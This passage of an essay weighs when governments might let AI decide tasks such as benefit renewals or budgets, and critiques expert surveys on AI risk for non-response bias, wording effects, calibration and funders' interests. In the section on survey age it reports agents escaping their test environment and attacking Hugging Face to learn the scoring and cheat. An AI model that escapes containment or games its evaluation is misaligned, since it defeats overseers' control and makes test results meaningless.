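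The budget therefore doesn't meet the conditions even if the system is very capable. Ministers could learn from a more accurate forecast how many operations a billion euros would pay for, but not whether those operations matter more than higher pensions. The budget also meets neither of Coglianese's requirements, a repeated task and a well-defined objective, while the renewal meets both.

Letting AI set the budget also comes much closer to what the joint statement rules out. A system that did this every year would influence how many soldiers, judges and teachers the country employs, and could weaken the institutions meant to supervise it. If the system were misaligned, people might notice only after several budgets. The worst the renewal software can do is keep paying people who no longer qualify.

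That restriction makes the renewal easier to accept, but wrong payments use public money, and claimants could face unexpected debts if the agency later demands it back. The agency could prevent those debts by agreeing not to recover payments its software renewed by mistake, unless the claimant gave false information. Some experts would still refuse, including the British participant who opposed any use of AI in benefit decisions.

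An expert who accepts the renewal might object if the agency also let the software stop payments. The task would still be narrow and easy to test, but a mistake could leave someone without rent money until they won an appeal. Conversely, an expert who refuses to let AI set the budget could accept a system that forecasts tax revenue or compares spending options for ministers. Ministers would still choose the priorities, and they could ask for a second forecast from people who don't use the same model.

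## How much weight can expert opinion bear?

Nobody appears to have asked a large, representative group of experts whether they endorse these terms for letting AI decide, though their endorsement would make the terms easier to defend. Most evidence of expert opinion comes from surveys on related questions, and those surveys have weaknesses too.

### Who answers

Most experts invited to take a survey on AI do not respond. The UCL survey by O'Donovan and colleagues lost people at every stage.

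| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 100% |
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |

The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the results come from 4.3% of those invited. Non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from people who don't, could therefore be large.

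In the survey, 9% of those analysed (about 383 people) said that AI's risks outweigh its benefits. The analysis includes no answers from the other 95,256 people invited. If 30% of them held the same view, the share among everyone invited would be about 29%.

The 30% is only an assumption. For it to be right, researchers who think the risks outweigh the benefits would have to be about a quarter as likely as everyone else to end up in the results. That difference is larger than the gaps AI Impacts found in its 2023 survey, where women took part at about 66% of the overall rate and people who had been undergraduates in Asia at 84%. But opinions about AI could affect participation more than gender or education does. The bias could also run the other way, if worried researchers are more eager to answer.

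O'Donovan and colleagues did not pay respondents, offered the survey only in English and accept that some self-selection is likely. AI Impacts did more to prevent it. Its invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and it paid respondents, typically $50. In 2023, 15% of those it contacted took part, and in the next wave the response rate fell to 10%, according to Portfolio. The best evidence that people already worried about AI did not greatly bias the 2023 results is that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at a median of 5%, the same as the whole group.

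A survey with a low response rate can still be useful. In August 2024, 91% of the people sampled from a Pew Research Center panel of American adults answered a survey. The rate drops to 3% if you include people who had declined to join the panel or had since left it. Pew can at least check its panel against census figures, but O'Donovan and colleagues could find no ready-made list of AI researchers.

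Whom a survey invites also matters. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that AI Impacts leaves out the main conferences on AI and ethics. One of them focuses on fairness, accountability and transparency, which are central to automated decisions about people. The omission therefore matters more for questions about government than for forecasts of technical progress.

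The Delphi panel has a different problem, because everyone on it had to work on AI governance and risk. About 40% of its members joined through a public form or professional networks rather than through invitations the team could track. Members rated only the risks in their own areas, and Saeri and colleagues warn that they may be especially concerned about those risks. Specialists usually know the most about a danger, but they seldom include people who think it is trivial.

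Field had only about ten safety researchers to compare with other experts, and even fewer may have rated the statements. All nine averages he reports for them are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that seven researchers gave ratings. If one of the seven changed an answer from 1 to 5, the group's average would rise by 0.57, which could close some of the narrower gaps between the groups but not the widest. Most of the safety researchers also came from one fellowship, so they may share views that other safety researchers don't.

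### What the question asks for

In the UCL survey, 77% of researchers chose misinformation from a list of possible harms, according to Tech Brew (2025). But when researchers were asked to write down their one top worry, only 8.8% of the answers mentioned it. Similarly, 65% chose the use of personal data without consent from the list, while 4.0% of written answers named privacy. Missing human oversight came up in 1.9% of written answers, but many more researchers might have chosen it from a list.

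A newspaper could accurately describe the 103 researchers in the October 2026 Cybernews survey as alarmed, hopeful or mainly worried about malicious use, depending on which answers it reported. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher, while nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity overall. When they had to choose the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9% chose malicious use and 28.2% chose economic and political effects, ahead of misalignment.

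Small changes to a question about probability can also change the answers. In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly in the long run, while another team's similar question produced 2%. Portfolio reports that in the latest wave, respondents gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2042, but a 50% chance of every occupation being automated only by 2098. The organisers can't fully explain the 56-year gap.

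The most extreme case comes from a different study, which AI Impacts describes. Its respondents first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than with the usual wording. A change that large would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million. AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents meant anything so small, because they would then have written 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is reasonable, but the result suggests that many people don't have a settled number in mind before they are asked.

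O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for such forecasts at all. They argue that doing so treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain and divided they are, and prevents them from describing the danger in their own terms. They add that an organisation focused on existential risk runs the AI Impacts series.

AI Impacts gives two reasons for asking experts to guess. First, people have often said that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and even rough guesses can show that this is false. Second, policy depends on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone states them. A government that regulates a technology, or decides not to, has guessed at its benefits and harms.

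The first reason is a good one because it requires only that many researchers take the danger seriously, not that the 5% be accurate. But it doesn't justify a ministry using 5% in a cost-benefit calculation, and AI Impacts itself says people should treat the numbers as rough estimates. The UCL approach is better for finding objections that a survey designer hasn't thought of, but its results are easy to misread too. The UCL team emphasises that only 3% named existential risk, but Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* says this figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI.

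### Do experts predict well?

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts, especially for unlikely events. If someone makes 20 predictions at 5%, about one should come true. If the real chance were 10%, about two would, and that difference could easily be luck. With 1,000 predictions, the totals would be about 50 and 100. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction this way.

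Individual answers on extinction also vary too much for most of them to be close to the truth. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered the general question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Averaging can cancel individual errors, but only if people don't all err in the same direction.

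One alternative is to ask superforecasters, who have predicted other events well. They joined AI specialists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 contest that led to the adversarial collaboration. Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament for an estimate of roughly a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century. They also cite research finding that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. They admit their own panel may be less calibrated than forecasters, but say they needed people with enough technical knowledge to tell 24 risks apart.

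Superforecasters are sometimes less sceptical than experts. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 2030 from experts, 2028 from superforecasters and 2037 from the public. When the survey began, the best test result at that success rate was for tasks that take an hour and a half. The organisation that runs the test added a newer model while the survey was open, so early and late respondents had different information. The institute has also concluded from recent test results that its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress.

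Part of the explanation may be professional habit. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation because researchers had promised too much. Academics became wary of predictions and preferred to report rigorous results. The paper says it is now hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers feel sure AI won't manage soon.

Some of the institute's forecasts also have wording problems. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objects to a question that described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and made respondents choose among the three. Someone who expected none of them would have had to pick the closest.

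Even if experts underestimate AI progress, they don't necessarily underestimate the danger of delegating government work to AI. A more capable system may make fewer mistakes on benefit claims, which strengthens the case for using it. But its capability may also lead an agency to dismiss the staff who could take the work back.

Skill at predicting test scores may not help much with political risks. A test has an agreed scoring method, earlier results form a trend, and forecasters soon learn whether they were right. Whether a government will keep an honest appeals process depends on elections, budgets, scandals and individual ministers. People may also disagree later about whether a predicted outcome has happened. If a forecaster had predicted that a machine would soon hold public office, observers could still argue about whether that came true when Albania announced its AI minister. Forecasts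 can also change what happens. If officials respond to a warning about surveillance by passing a law against it, the warning may look wrong because the law prevented the surveillance.

Knowledge of a particular institution may be worth more here than skill at forecasting technology. Peter Whiteford knew how benefits worked, so he saw in 2017 that Australia's income averaging would produce false debts, which forecasting skill would not have revealed.

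### Interests on every side

People who build AI for a living have reasons to play down its dangers. In the UCL survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Their pay may have influenced them, but they may also have joined companies because they were already less worried. Company researchers and the others gave similar answers on whether AI affects some groups in society differently from others.

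Employees who warn about AI have interests too. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with twelve current and former staff of leading AI companies, published by the non-profit Palisade Research. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the danger. His colleague Mary Phuong told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. A warning from inside a company may help sell its product by making the product sound powerful, but may also lead to rules that limit sales. We can't tell from a person's job alone which effect matters more.

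The interviews don't show how common such views are at these companies. Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety teams are overrepresented.

Researchers who study expert opinion also depend on funders, and may already have taken a position in public:

- The fellowship that supplied most of Field's safety researchers also funded his study.
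- Open Philanthropy both paid for the adversarial collaboration and helped to find participants.
- Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the Delphi study and reviewed its design, though Saeri and colleagues say it didn't influence the results.
- AI Impacts says that money for its surveys is easy to find, so it has little reason to please its funders.
- O'Donovan and colleagues argue that a few powerful voices dominate the debate on AI, and their survey supports this argument.

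None of this shows that anyone distorted a result. The Delphi team has published its data, which makes distortion easier to detect. A finding is also more credible when it goes against what the researchers expected. O'Donovan and colleagues had predicted that AI researchers would think very differently from the public, but reported that the two groups' views of AI's harms were surprisingly similar.

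People who comment on AI in government may have conflicts of interest. A minister may gain from announcing savings, a company from selling the software, a union from protecting jobs, and a campaign group from describing a scandal. Agreement between people with opposing interests, such as the two camps in the Asterisk statement, is therefore stronger evidence than agreement among people who all sell AI to governments.

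### How old the answers are

Almost all the surveys in this debate predate the July 2026 security test in which OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. SMARTmania reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them so that they could cheat.

| Who answered | When | Time before the attack |
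|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers, on trust and governance | September to October 2019 | Almost 7 years |
| Language-technology specialists | May to June 2022 | About 4 years |
| AI Impacts respondents, 2023 wave | Autumn 2023 | Under 3 years |
| UCL respondents | June to July 2024 | About 2 years |
| AI Impacts respondents, latest wave | From December 2024 | About 19 months |
| Delphi panel | September to November 2025 | About 8 months |

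The latest AI Impacts results were already about 21 months old when they came out in September 2026.

Expert opinion doesn't become outdated at a steady rate, so a one-year-old survey can be more out of date than a six-year-old one. In 2016, AI Impacts respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2061. By 2022 that date had moved only two years, to 2059, but by 2023 it had moved another twelve, to 2047.

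Expert opinion also goes out of date faster on some questions than on others. In 2019, few researchers had seen an AI agent carry out a long series of actions, so their answers from then are of little use in deciding whether to give one access to a ministry's computers. Whether a claimant deserves to be told why a claim was refused depends much less on recent technology. Answers about trust in governments can go out of date after an election, even if AI hasn't changed.

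### What can a layperson do when experts disagree?

Few voters or ministers can check the technical arguments themselves. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) that a layperson can look at how well each expert answers the other side, how many other experts agree, their qualifications and reputation, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before. He thought past success might be the best guide.

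The number of experts who agree matters only if they formed their views at least partly independently. If a hundred followers repeat whatever their teacher says, their agreement adds nothing to the teacher's opinion. The same applies to language models. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* found that models' estimates averaged 10.2%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models agree far more closely than researchers do, but they learn from much of the same text, so asking another hundred models would add much less evidence than a hundred independent estimates would.

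Other philosophers ask what two equally well-informed people should do when they disagree. Adam Elga argues that each should give the other's view as much weight as their own. Thomas Kelly replies that the original evidence still counts, so someone who judged it correctly need not move halfway towards someone who didn't. A layperson comparing two experts isn't in the position of either one, but might still be tempted to settle on a view halfway between theirs.

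Two methods of averaging expert estimates can differ widely even when both weight the experts equally. At the start of the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.1% and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. The ordinary average is about 12.6%. Converting the estimates to odds (1 to 999 and 1 to 3), multiplying them and taking the square root gives odds of about 1 to 55, or 1.8%, which is about a seventh of the ordinary average.

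It is often more useful to ask whether any estimate in the experts' range would change the decision. If an agency can easily correct a system's mistakes and switch it off without harming anyone, it may be reasonable to try the system even if the more worried expert is right. If a mistake would be permanent, even the less worried expert's estimate of the risk may be too high to accept. This doesn't settle the cases in between, where the layperson still has to decide whom to believe.

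The weight an expert's opinion deserves also depends on which part of the question it addresses. A machine-learning researcher may be the best person to judge whether a test would reveal a fault, and an administrative lawyer may be the best person to judge whether an appeal would be effective. Neither has special authority on how to weigh speed against a fair hearing. Philosophers dispute whether moral experts exist, and a claimant who has gone without a payment may understand that trade-off better than the researcher or the lawyer.

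### The question still missing

A useful survey would describe one specific decision and ask whether a government should let AI make it. For example:

"A public agency wants to use software to decide whether people keep a disability benefit. The decisions take effect without an official's approval. In independent tests, the software was wrong in 2% of cases and officials in 6%. Claimants can appeal to a trained official, and payments continue until the appeal is settled. Should the law allow this?"

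Respondents could answer yes, no, or only with further conditions, which they would name. They would separately estimate how likely a serious failure is. Having both answers would show whether people who say no do so because they expect the system to fail or because they would object even if it worked.

The researchers could vary the details at random, as Lushenko did with American officers. They could use four decisions (a benefit renewal, a benefit refusal, bail and a national budget), each with or without human approval, with or without an effective appeal, and at three levels of accuracy, for a total of 48 versions. If 1,000 experts each judged six, every version would receive about 125 answers, and the comparison between approved and unapproved decisions would have 3,000 answers on each side.

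The sample would need to include AI researchers, safety specialists, administrative lawyers, caseworkers and people who study public institutions, with separate results for each group. The invitation shouldn't reveal the subject, and the researchers should pay enough that people without strong views on it also respond. They could then offer a random group of those who declined a larger payment to answer two or three questions, and use the answers to estimate how far off the first results were.
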